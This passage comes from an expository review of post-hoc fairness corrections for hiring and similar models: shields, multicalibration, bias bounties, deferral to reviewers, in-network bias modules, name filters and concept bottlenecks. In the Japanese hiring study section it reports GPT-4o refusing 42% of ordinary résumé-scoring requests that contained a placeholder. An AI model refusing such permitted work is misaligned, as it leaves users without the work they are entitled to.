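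In one COMPAS example, COMMOD raised the ratio between the two racial groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.60 to 0.78. It changed 8% of predictions, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. The explanation showed that the changes were concentrated among older defendants. An employer who found the same pattern would have to check whether correcting a racial bias had created an age bias.

Limiting the number of changed decisions can also discourage levelling down. In the hiring example, raising the ratio of selection rates to 80% requires accepting 148 more applicants from B or 185 fewer from A. More generally, Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that a limited number of changes raises this ratio most when they are all made in one group. But the calculation ignores accuracy, and other changes may be better once accuracy is considered.

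### When the second model is wrong

| Method | Criterion it can target | Group needed at decision time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias-only ensemble | None directly | No |
| Rule Eraser | None directly; tested on equalized odds | No |
| FRAPPÉ | Any gap that can serve as a training penalty | No |
| COMMOD | Demographic parity or equalized odds | No |

None of these methods guarantees its criterion for new applicants when the original model is a neural network, and errors in the second model directly affect the decision. For example, if an applicant from B has an application that looks typical of A, the patch model may return A's rate of 56% instead of B's 30%. The applicant's score then falls from 0.40 to 0.34 instead of rising to 0.61. As with probability-weighted thresholds, the correction leaves most of the gap in place if applications contain no clues about the group.

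Zhang, Lu and Sang corrected two biases in a classifier of car photos by subtracting the outputs of two patch models, and both biases fell by more than 80%. However, corrections for attributes that overlap heavily, such as ethnicity and religion, can interfere with each other, because subtracting both could remove the shared part twice.

A correction can become outdated too. Suppose the vendor repairs its model, so that the qualified applicants from A and B who used to score 0.90 and 0.80 now both score 0.857. The old patch model would still subtract A's advantage and B's disadvantage, giving the applicant from A 0.80 and the applicant from B 0.90. The bias would be as large as before but would now favor B, so the employer needs to measure the bias again and refit the patch model after every update.

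## Monitors, patches and human review of decisions

The operator can keep checking and correcting decisions while the model is in use, with help from software, outside auditors or human reviewers, instead of refitting a correction after each update.

The simplest process of this kind is a monitor, which tracks the gap between groups without changing anything. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the gap in past decisions from the underlying gap in the process that produces them. A monitor can calculate the first exactly from running totals but has to estimate the second. If the hiring model has accepted 11 of 20 applicants from group A and 6 of 20 from group B, the past gap is exactly 25 percentage points, but a 95% interval for the underlying gap runs from about -5 to 55 points.

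If each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, a monitor that computes new intervals indefinitely will almost surely produce a wrong one at some point. An operator who acts on every alarm therefore needs wider intervals, with a 95% chance that all of them are right.

### Fairness shields

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, let the monitor overrule the model. For each applicant, their shield receives the group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing it, and then issues the final decision. It doesn't use the application itself. The operator chooses a number of decisions, T, and a limit on the gap, κ. The shield then minimises

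expected total cost of changes, subject to gap ≤ κ after T decisions in every possible sequence.

Engineers calculate the shield backwards from the last decision. A finished sequence has value 0 if its gap is within the limit and infinity if it isn't. At any earlier point, the value is

v = average over possible next applicants of the smaller of (v after following the model) and (v after changing the decision + cost of the change).

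The shield picks the option with the lower penalty each time. For demographic parity, the penalty depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted, so the computer doesn't have to store every possible sequence. For 100 decisions, the calculation took about a second.

Computing the average requires estimating how often each group applies and what the model recommends, and the method assumes these probabilities stay fixed. If the estimate is wrong, the shield still keeps the gap within the limit but may change more decisions than necessary.

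A short sequence shows how this differs from fairness on average. Suppose an employer decides on eight applicants, four from each group, and allows a gap of 25 points. A model that accepts everyone with probability one half is fair on average, but it exceeds this limit in 29% of such windows. In one of them, the decisions might be:

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
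| Group | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | B |
| Model | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shield | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

After six decisions, A's selection rate is 75% and nobody from B has a place. The shield has to accept both remaining applicants, however weak they are, even if applicants 3 and 5 were stronger. If all changes count equally and the order of the groups is known, waiting this long minimizes the expected number of changes. Changing the decision on applicant 3 would definitely add one, whereas the model might have accepted later applicants from B anyway.

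The last applicant can also constrain the decisions on all the earlier ones. If 99 of 100 applicants come from group A and the last comes from group B, B's selection rate will be 0% or 100%. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the shield must already have accepted at least 90% of A's applicants or rejected at least 90% of them. Cano and colleagues consider such sequences rare.

In tests on census, bank, credit and reoffending data, unshielded models exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while shielded models never exceeded it. With a 10-point limit, shielding for demographic parity usually reduced accuracy by less than 2%, and by at most 8.7%. For equal opportunity, the loss ranged from under 2% to about 60%. The equal-opportunity shield also requires information after each decision on whether the applicant was qualified,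 which an employer rarely has for people it rejects.

### From one window to the next

A shield that works in every window can still fail over a longer period. Suppose the first window has 10 applicants from group A and 90 from group B, and the employer accepts 10% of each group. The second window has 90 from A and 10 from B, and the employer accepts 90% of each. Neither window has a gap in acceptance rates, but across both windows the employer has accepted 82 of 100 applicants from A and 18 of 100 from B.

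Cano and colleagues prove that repeating the same shield keeps the demographic-parity gap within its limit if equal numbers from both groups arrive in every window. Their tests never met this condition, but the gap still stayed within the limit in about 96% of runs. Recalculating the shield at the start of each window, using the totals so far, kept the gap within the limit in every run.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace sudden interventions with a lottery. Their shield overrules only decisions that push the gap away from its target, and it does so more often when the gap is larger. To shrink the hiring model's 26-point selection gap to 5 points in the long run, the chance of overruling such a decision when the gap is 5 points must be

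(0.26 - 0.05)/(1 + 0.26) = 1/6.

The shield then rejects a sixth of the people the model accepts from A and accepts a sixth of those it rejects from B, which gives selection rates of 46.7% for A and 41.7% for B. In the long run this amounts to a randomised correction, but the chance that the shield changes a particular decision depends on earlier decisions.

If the model's selection rates stay fixed, the gap converges to the target with probability 1. The chance that it lies outside a wider short-term limit becomes very small as decisions accumulate. In tests with 500 people at a time, the energy shield's final gap averaged 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 for the repeated shield and 7.2 for the recalculated one. But the energy shield changed about 25 decisions per run, while the recalculated shield changed only about 6.

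Both kinds of shield protect group totals but guarantee nothing for individual applicants, and they can equalize outcomes by treating one group worse instead of treating the other better. A penalty for changing a decision that rises with the model's confidence would steer changes towards borderline applicants, but the 2024 experiments used the same penalty for everyone. Because a shield uses each applicant's group to decide, it raises the same legal problems as group-specific thresholds.

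### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Shields correct decisions without improving the scores behind them. Patching by audit looks for groups whose scores are wrong and corrects those scores. *Multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a list. The groups may overlap, such as members of B, applicants over 50, and members of B over 50. The standard procedure is a loop:

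1. Divide each group into bands by score.
2. In each band, compare the average score with the share of people who were actually qualified.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the scores in that band by the difference.
4. Repeat until no band in any group exceeds the tolerance, because a shift for one group can disturb another that overlaps with it.

Suppose 100 members of B over 50 have scores of about 0.35, but 55 of them are qualified. Adding 0.20 to their scores lowers the mean squared error over all 2,000 applicants by 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.002. Every exact shift lowers the error in this way, and the error can't go below zero, so the loop must end. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the loop can start from any model. To correct new applicants' scores, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) saves the shifts as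 a list of rules and applies them in order.

*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker requirement that each group's average score match its share of qualified people. The same loop can enforce it without the bands. If half of a group scores 0.3 and the other half scores 0.7, but 50% of the people at each score are qualified, the group's average of 0.5 is correct even though both scores are misleading.

Multicalibration prevents scores from being systematically too high or too low for the listed groups, relative to the recorded labels, so it reproduces any bias in those labels. It also doesn't equalise selection rates or error rates across groups, and doing so generally conflicts with calibration.

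Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On five datasets of personal records, the algorithms didn't reduce the calibration error of the worst-served group when the model was a simple neural network. The algorithms could help large image and language models, and models that were initially poorly calibrated. Ordinary calibration methods, which adjust everyone's scores by the same formula, sometimes did nearly as well.

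Part of the problem is a lack of data. The operator can't also train the model on records set aside for patching, and in small groups it is easy to mistake chance for an error. In the theory that Hansen and colleagues cite, halving the permitted error requires 16 times as many people. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) adds that the algorithms have to round scores repeatedly to a fixed set of values.

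*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that has done better at a much larger scale, in hundreds of models at Meta. The user lists features, such as age and country, and decision trees search for combinations where the scores are wrong. The method stops when another round of corrections no longer helps on held-out data, and it leaves the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models, it improved a standard measure of prediction error in 88.7% of cases. These results measure overall prediction quality, not how far the method closes gaps between protected groups. An employer with 2,000 past applicants is closer to the small-data setting, and might do better to try ordinary calibration first and check the result in each group.

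### Paying outsiders to find errors

The operator may not know which groups to list. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes paying outsiders to find them. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, along with a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the operator's current model, which shows that some of the errors are avoidable. The operator tests the submission on held-out data and accepts it if the group and the improvement are both large enough. The operator then uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else.

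Suppose the hiring model is wrong about 60 of the 200 applicants with vocational qualifications, and a participant's model is wrong about only 40 of them. Accepting the patch lowers the overall error rate from 21% to 20%. If rewards are proportional to this reduction, the operator can cap the total reward in advance, because all the patches together can't lower the error rate by more than the original 21 percentage points.

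A later patch for applicants over 50 might work badly for those with vocational qualifications. If it raises the error rate of a group that an earlier patch repaired, the system goes back to using an earlier version of the model for that group, so the group's error rate never rises by more than a small amount. Retraining under a fairness constraint often has to reduce one group's accuracy to improve another's. A bounty avoids this trade-off by letting the model become more complicated with each patch.

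This guarantee covers each group's errors but not the gaps between groups. A patch that helps only A would satisfy it, and a patch for B could reduce B's true positive rate. For example, rejecting the 60 unqualified applicants the model accepts from B, along with 20 of the qualified ones, would cut B's errors from 220 to 180 but lower its true positive rate from 60% to 55%.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair errors caused by unrepresentative data or missing features. But if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to lower it, the operator knows where to collect better data. Incorrect labels are harder to notice, because the held-out data contain them too.

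A bounty also helps nobody until someone finds the problem. Participants need data to build their models, and job applications are difficult to provide. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of existing programmes, describes the concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on what participants find.

### Passing cases to a person

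A model can also leave difficult cases to a human reviewer. This is called a *reject option*, where "reject" means declining to decide. For example, the model might turn down applicants who score below 0.4, accept those who score above 0.6 and refer the rest to the reviewer. Reject-option post-processing, by contrast, decides such borderline cases automatically.

Abstention assumes that the reviewer will do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this depends on the case. Ordinary methods charge the model a fixed price for every case it passes on. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, charges it for the reviewer's errors:

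loss = the model's loss if it decides, or the reviewer's loss if it passes the case on.

Ordinary abstention passes a case to the reviewer when the model's chance of being wrong exceeds a fixed threshold, while learning to defer does so when the reviewer is less likely to be wrong than the model. With a threshold of 30%, if the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about an applicant and the reviewer is wrong about half of such applicants, ordinary abstention passes the case on but learning to defer keeps it. If the model has a 25% chance of being wrong and the reviewer only 10%, ordinary abstention keeps the case but learning to defer passes it on. The operator can add a penalty for the equalized-odds gap in the combined decisions of model and reviewer.

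Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on COMPAS and on health records. The reviewers were computer models with access to information that the main model lacked. One was strongly biased, and another had 30% of its decisions reversed for one subgroup, such as younger defendants. Learning to defer did better than ordinary abstention with both. With the second reviewer, it deferred fewer cases from the subgroup that the reviewer judged unreliably, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

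These experiments don't guarantee that decisions will meet any fairness criterion, and the simulated reviewers always behaved the same way. A human reviewer may get tired or leave the company, and the operator then has to collect new decisions and outcomes before retraining the model. For a small group, there may be too few past reviews to estimate how often the reviewer is wrong. Applicants whose cases the model passes to a reviewer may also wait longer, and most of these applicants may come from group B if its scores cluster near the threshold.

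### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

A reviewer often sees the model's recommendation before deciding. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) tested the effect of this by having 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups. According to the summary of the results in *BiasLab* (2026), people selected candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased AI they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

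The participants showed no racial preference without AI, so choosing less prejudiced reviewers would probably not have solved the problem. But the 90% figure is the highest, and it doesn't show how often reviewers in an ordinary hiring department would defer to a model. Asking the model to explain its decision may not help reviewers either, since the explanation may leave out race even when race changed the decision.

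Human review can lose most of its benefit when reviewers defer to the model. Suppose the employer asks a reviewer to reconsider the 140 highest-scoring applicants from B that the model rejected, and 80 of them are qualified. A perfect reviewer would raise B's true positive rate from 60% to 80%, the same as A's. A reviewer who confirms nine out of ten rejections without evaluating them, and judges the rest perfectly, would raise it to only 62%.

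As a safeguard, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the model's. *Fairness Shields* suggests another safeguard, letting a shield correct the model's recommendations before they reach the reviewer. Reviewers who tend to follow the model might also follow the corrected recommendations, but Cano and colleagues didn't test this with people. With either safeguard, the operator should monitor the reviewers' final decisions as well as the recommendations, because reviewers can add their own bias.

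## Modules inside the model and filters in front of it

Shields and human reviewers act after the model produces a recommendation. An intermediary can also act earlier, inside the network, between two layers, or before the application reaches it. The original weights stay frozen, so the operator can restore the old model by removing the intermediary.

### Equalising associations inside a language model

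Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, add such a component to large language models. They assume that a model stores a stereotype in much the same way as a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", certain layers produce activations that lead to the answer "Seattle". Given "The violence was carried out by a", similar layers may produce activations that lead to "Muslim". Their method has four steps:

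1. ChatGPT lists stereotypes about each group, up to 100 per protected attribute, and writes ten sentences about each that end with the group's name. Cutting off the name leaves about 1,000 unfinished prompts.
2. The engineer runs the language model on every prompt and records each layer's activations, along with the probability of each group's name as the next word.
3. For each layer, a small network called a prober learns to predict those probabilities from the activations. The engineer keeps the layers where it predicts best, nine out of 32 in the smaller models.
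4. When the model answers a real question, the prober estimates the group probabilities at each of these layers. If they are unequal, the module moves the activations a small step in the direction that makes them more equal, and repeats this up to 20 times. A cap, set as a multiple of the layer's usual variation, limits how far any activation can move.

To decide when to stop, the module calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal probabilities,

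sum over groups of p × log(p × n),

where p is a group's estimated probability and n is the number of groups. This is 0 when all groups are equally likely, and the module stops once it falls below 0.03. With two groups at 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.19, so the module adjusts the activations. At 60% and 40% it is 0.02, so the module accepts the remaining difference.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on BBQ, the same question test on which an edit made a model answer less often. In LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, stereotyping fell by an average of 84.42% on questions that the text answers and 80.36% on questions that it leaves open. The strongest competing method, which fine-tunes the model on texts with words like "he" and "she" swapped, reduced stereotyping by about 63% and 42%. In the 13B version, preparing the module took 2.28 minutes, compared with 907.70 minutes for the competing method. However,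 the module increased the time per answer from 0.050 to 0.152 seconds.

The averages give every protected attribute the same weight, however small its original bias. For race, the score on open questions fell from 0.07% to 0.00%, which counts as a complete removal. The results for religion are more informative, because scores on both kinds of question fell from about 10% to about -1%.

The module didn't change accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, in any of four models. On BBQ, accuracy fell by 3.63%, partly because the module overcorrected. For example, when a text said a boy was good at maths, the model might answer "the girl". With the module, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B got 37.5% of the age questions and 32.6% of the religion questions right, while guessing at random among the three options would get 33%. Random guessing would also produce a bias score near zero, so a low bias score from a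 model this inaccurate is weak evidence of fairness.

### When the module is too strong

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the module for comparison in *MASCRDM*, a paper on detecting bias during training. They added it to versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on data containing stereotypes. At first they capped changes at four times the usual variation and allowed 20 steps, the values Xiao and colleagues had used for age. Several bias scores fell substantially, but the models' free-form answers often stopped making sense.

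They therefore reported results for a milder setting, with a cap equal to the usual variation, three steps and three layers. In Llama, this setting lowered the bias score on open questions from 3.97 to 2.26 but raised it on settled questions from 2.79 to 3.37, and accuracy fell from 47.1% to 45.8%. Qwen showed the same pattern.

The main tests in *Fairness Mediator* could not have revealed the loss of meaning, because they compared only the probabilities of fixed answers. Xiao and colleagues also ran one test with free-form answers, but scored only how often the answers were biased. *MASCRDM* proposes a competing method and used different models, so it doesn't show that strong settings always fail. Still, an employer whose model also writes summaries or letters should read some of that text before relying on a bias score.

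### Equal associations and equal decisions

The module is meant to make each group equally probable given a concept, whereas equalized odds compares the probability of acceptance given a person's group and qualifications. In the hiring example, a model with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups would accept 560 people from A and 440 from B. A would make up 56% of those accepted and 60% of those both accepted and qualified. A model that learned from these fair decisions would correctly associate "accepted" somewhat more with A, and forcing the association to 50% would move the model away from equalized odds.

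Equal associations don't guarantee demographic parity either, because the prober learns from sentences about stereotypes and a model may use other information when it scores an application. Its earlier layers could associate "violence" equally with both groups while later layers still penalised a school whose students are mostly members of B.

Xiao and colleagues did find smaller gaps in a decision task, in which LLaMA-2-Chat 13B predicted income from the Adult census data. The module reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.16 to 0.04, and between racial groups from 0.23 to 0.01. The average of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 0.09 to 0.05 for gender and from 0.12 to 0.02 for race. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.5%. These are good results, but no part of the method specifically targets these gaps, so an employer would have to measure them in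 its own decisions.

### Modules that switch on and off

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, train a module to hide the protected attribute itself. They wanted a removable module because the attribute is sometimes relevant. For example, a search engine may need to consider gender when someone asks about pregnancy, but not about becoming a chief executive.

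Their module is a list of small changes, δ, to the network's weights, θ. The network uses θ + δ when the module is on and θ when it is off. Training δ lowers the task loss and makes it harder for an adversary to predict the group, with a penalty for each weight changed. In BERT-Base, δ changes at most 1% of the weights, and in one case only 0.01%.

On the Bias in Bios dataset, the researchers added the module to a finished network and trained a new classifier to recover gender from the network's representations. The module reduced the classifier's accuracy, averaged over men and women, from 67.2% to 61.6% (chance is 50%). The network predicted professions as well as before. Training the module alongside the network lowered the classifier's accuracy to 53.7%, but an operator with a finished network would have to retrain it for this.

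An operator can also combine modules. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained one module for gender and another for age on a set of tweets, then switched on both. Accuracy at recovering the writer's gender fell from 70.4% to 57.7%, and accuracy at recovering the writer's age group, out of five, fell from 53.6% to 32.0%. Each module used alone had lowered accuracy on its own attribute by about as much.

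### A dial for the strength of removal

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replace the switch with a dial. An adapter is a small network that engineers insert after a layer of a larger one. Here it calculates a number v for each activation and multiplies that activation by

gate = 1 - log₂(1 + ω)/(1 + eᵛ),

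where the operator sets ω anywhere from 0 to 1. At 0, every gate equals 1 and the network behaves as it did before. At 1, a gate with v = -2 equals 0.12, so it shrinks an activation of 10 to 1.2, while a gate with v = 2 shrinks it only to 8.8. At ω = 0.5, the same activations become 4.8 and 9.3. Training the adapter at full strength teaches it which activations to shrink, and it needs no further training for the settings in between.

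Masoudian and colleagues tested the dial on a search engine, using questions whose results should not depend on gender. They trained the engine first, then froze it and trained the gates. In the table, ranking quality is higher when the first relevant result appears nearer the top, and neutrality is higher when the top ten results favour neither male nor female words.

| Version | Ranking quality | Neutrality |
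| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates off | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Whole network trained with a strong fairness penalty | 0.079 | 0.972 |

Full strength reduced ranking quality by 28%, while training the whole network to be equally neutral reduced it by 66%. The operator can also try every strength setting on one trained model, whereas changing the penalty weight requires another training run.

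The dial controls how much the gates change the activations, but it doesn't limit any gap in decisions. Masoudian and colleagues compared true positive rates in classification tasks and found that removing information about the attribute did not necessarily narrow the gap. On the biographies, the gap shrank only slightly.

An adjustable remedy is also easy to weaken. Masoudian and colleagues say that a model that can make biased decisions on request would be dangerous in uses such as job recommendation. An employer should therefore choose one setting, test it and keep recruiters from changing it. If recruiters could change it for each applicant, two people with the same application could get different decisions.

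### Corrections to each feature

It is hard to tell what a gate has changed about an applicant, because individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) makes the changes visible by applying them to the original features. A network f calculates a correction w = f(x) for an applicant with features x, and the decision model receives

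z = x + w.

If x is four years of experience and a test score of 70, and w is (0, 5), the decision model receives four years and a score of 75. A reader can see from w that the correction added five points to the test score and did not change experience.

Cerrato and Köppel (2022), who also co-wrote the paper, describe two ways to get these corrections. The first is to train an ordinary fairness network whose output must have the same features as its input. They report that adding this restriction to existing methods reduced performance only negligibly. The second is to use a pair of reversible networks to map people from different groups into a single group. The correction is then the difference between each person's original and mapped features. They hope such corrections will help organisations meet the "right to an explanation" in EU privacy law, although it is unclear how much detail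 that right requires.

A visible correction may still be hard to justify. In an example from law school admissions, the network changes applicants' scores on the LSAT, the standard entrance test. If an employer changed hiring test scores this way because of race or sex, it would have a record of what looks like the score adjustment that US employment law prohibits. *Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, leaves open whether learning such corrections is desirable. These corrections also require features with clear meanings, so they don't help much when software turns a whole résumé into a vector.

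### Adding false information about the group

*Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds the same learned pattern to every input instead of correcting each applicant's features. This *fairness trigger* is a few extra vectors after the last word of a text, or a border or patch on a photo. Training adjusts only the trigger, using the task loss and an adversary that tries to predict the group, as in adversarial retraining.

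Adding the same trigger to every application can reduce a difference between groups because the trigger can overwhelm the real clues about group membership. Suppose the odds that an applicant belongs to A are 4 to 1 based on one application and 1 to 4 based on another, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. A trigger that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises these probabilities to 99.98% and 99.6%. The model now treats both applicants as almost certain members of A, so the inferred group can no longer make much difference to their scores.

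Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that equalized odds holds in the limit where the trigger perfectly indicates one group. The proof assumes that every feature depends directly on either the label or the group, but not both, and that the model combines the two kinds of evidence separately. An entry like "captain of the women's chess club" breaks the first assumption because it shows both leadership and gender. The model must also never have trained on inputs with the trigger, because it could have learned to ignore the trigger.

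One test involved predicting hair colour from celebrity photos, with gender as the protected attribute. At similar accuracy, the trigger left 10.5% less bias than retraining under one fairness criterion and 36.5% less under the other. Training the trigger took a hundredth as much data as training the original model. But it requires the model's gradients, and the text version needs a way to insert vectors that don't correspond to words, so an employer that can only send text to a rented model can't use it.

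### Removing names in Japanese hiring

Anyone can delete names and pronouns from an application before sending it to a model. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared this filter with an instruction to ignore gender. They took 60 real, anonymised American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them into the standard Japanese format. They paired each résumé with a senior and a junior role, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse.

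The researchers submitted each résumé under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato, and asked five models to score it from 1 to 10. They tested the models with no intervention, with the instruction and with the filter, making 43,200 requests in total. The instruction, in Japanese, told the models to ignore names and gender completely, not to infer gender from a name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements.

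Without any intervention, female names scored 0.162 points higher on the overall evaluation (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). The advantage appeared in all four roles. Female names also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan.

With the instruction, female names still had an overall advantage of 0.137 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The table shows the advantage of female names in each model, divided by the standard deviation of the paired score differences.

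| Model | No intervention | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 | still significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 (not significant) | 0.125 |

The study tested only one wording, and its margin of error includes a reduction of up to 0.068 points. But Karvonen and Marks also found that anti-bias instructions stop working once a prompt contains realistic details about the employer, so employers have little reason to rely on them.

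The filter was OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a separate model that finds personal information and replaces it with a placeholder. It found every name. In a statistical model of the scores with and without names, the names gave women an advantage of 0.139 points, and the filter reduced it by 0.135. Removing the names barely changed average scores.

The reduction was nearly complete because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name and became identical once the filter removed it. The result shows that the filter can reliably detect Japanese names and that the name caused the difference in scores. It doesn't show how well the filter would work on résumés that reveal gender in other ways.

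The models gave different scores even to identical prompts in 17% of pairs, although the researchers had set them to vary their answers as little as possible. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.57 points, about four times the average advantage of a female name. A filter does not reduce this randomness, which could decide the outcome for an applicant near the threshold.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with the placeholder, so the results for the filter cover only the other four models. Hoffstedde and colleagues blame a conflict with GPT-4o's safety filter. A more ordinary placeholder, such as "Candidate 17", might avoid the problem, but they didn't test one. An employer should check for refusals before using a filter, and make sure the software doesn't record a refusal as a rejection of the candidate.

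### What a filter guarantees

Write r for the filter, h for the model, and T(X,m) and T(X,f) for the male and female versions of an application. If the filter turns both versions into the same text, then

h(r(T(X,m))) = h(r(T(X,f))),

apart from random variation in the model's answers. The audit bias is therefore zero for any model, however prejudiced, and the employer doesn't need to know anything about its weights. None of the modules inside the network offers such a simple guarantee.

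But the guarantee covers only the signals the filter removes. If T also changes "waitress" to "waiter", or a women's football team to a men's one, a filter that deletes names and pronouns produces two different texts, and the model may score them differently. The biographies in Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiment contained no names or pronouns, yet a classifier could recover gender from the network's representations with 67.2% accuracy. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite evidence that hobbies and languages can also bias a model's hiring decisions after names are removed.

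The guarantee also does not cover gaps between groups of real applicants, and those gaps hardly changed in the Texas teaching applications. If the hiring model rejects qualified people from B because of the schools they attended, removing their names leaves its true positive rates at 0.80 and 0.60.

Deleting more text would remove more signals, but also qualifications. A language model could instead rewrite the application, changing "waitress" to "restaurant server" and "president of a sorority" to "president of a student society". Xiao and colleagues mention a related method in which a language model rewrites a prompt to reduce cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that needn't involve groups of people.

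Rewriting can introduce a new bias if the language model leaves out achievements or makes them sound more impressive for one group than another. The Japanese study couldn't detect this because Claude converted each résumé once, before the researchers added the male and female names. An employer could test for it by having the language model rewrite the male and female versions of the same application separately. If the two rewrites differ, the zero-bias guarantee no longer holds, and the employer has to measure whether the decision model scores them differently.

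## Making the model decide through named criteria

A filter removes only the signals of group membership that someone thought to list. An operator can do the reverse and list the criteria that should count, so that the model decides from those and nothing else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts for this purpose. The first part, g, turns an input x into scores on a fixed list of named criteria, which they call concepts. The second part, f, receives only those scores:

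c = g(x), prediction = f(c).

For an employer, the criteria might include "has managed a team" and "writes clearly". If the network overlooks an applicant's management experience, a recruiter can correct that one score, and f recalculates the prediction. Engineers can convert an existing network by resizing one layer to one neuron per criterion, then retraining. For this they need past applications labelled with the outcome and the right answer for every criterion.

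Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true values of the criteria while g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by lowering

prediction loss + λ × criteria loss.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. On knee X-rays, with ten criteria such as bone spurs, a jointly trained bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network. On photos of 200 bird species, with 112 criteria such as wing colour, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of birds, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and bottlenecks trained by the other two methods about 24%.

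### Information hidden in the scores

A score can contain more than the answer to its question. Suppose a network scores "has managed a team" at 0.97 for experienced managers from group A and 0.93 for those from group B. For applicants without the experience, it gives 0.07 in group A and 0.03 in group B. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the decimals reveal each applicant's group, and f can use them. Researchers call this *leakage*. Joint training encourages it because any extra information that helps predict the label lowers the loss, and group membership helps predict the label if the labels are biased against B.

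Leakage can occur even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two criteria, "is a four" and "is a five". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. None of the digits was a four or a five, so the true answers were always "no" and couldn't help separate odd from even. The second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities that depended on a digit's shape, so they also carried information about which digit it was.

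An incomplete list of criteria makes leakage worse. In another of their tests, the label depended on three unrelated criteria, but the list included only two. A model given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have contained information about the third criterion.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mentions two common remedies, training g and f separately and using yes/no scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no would solve the problem in the management example. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no criteria can together capture more about the data than one might expect, so a long list of criteria could still reveal the group.

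Researchers test for leakage in several ways. One is to replace the network's scores with the true values of the criteria and see whether f still works. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two networks that both got over 99% of the criteria right and predicted the label equally well. With the true values, one did as well as a model trained on them, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. A drop like this shows leakage, but its absence doesn't rule leakage out. They therefore also measure it directly as

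I(ĉ; y)/H(y) - I(c; y)/H(y),

where the first term is the share of the information about the label y that the network's score ĉ contains, and the second is the share that the true value c contains.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage using the criteria least related to the label. It trains one classifier to predict the label from the true values of these criteria and another to predict it from the network's scores for them. If the second classifier does better, that indicates leakage. An operator concerned about gender could run the same test with gender as the label.

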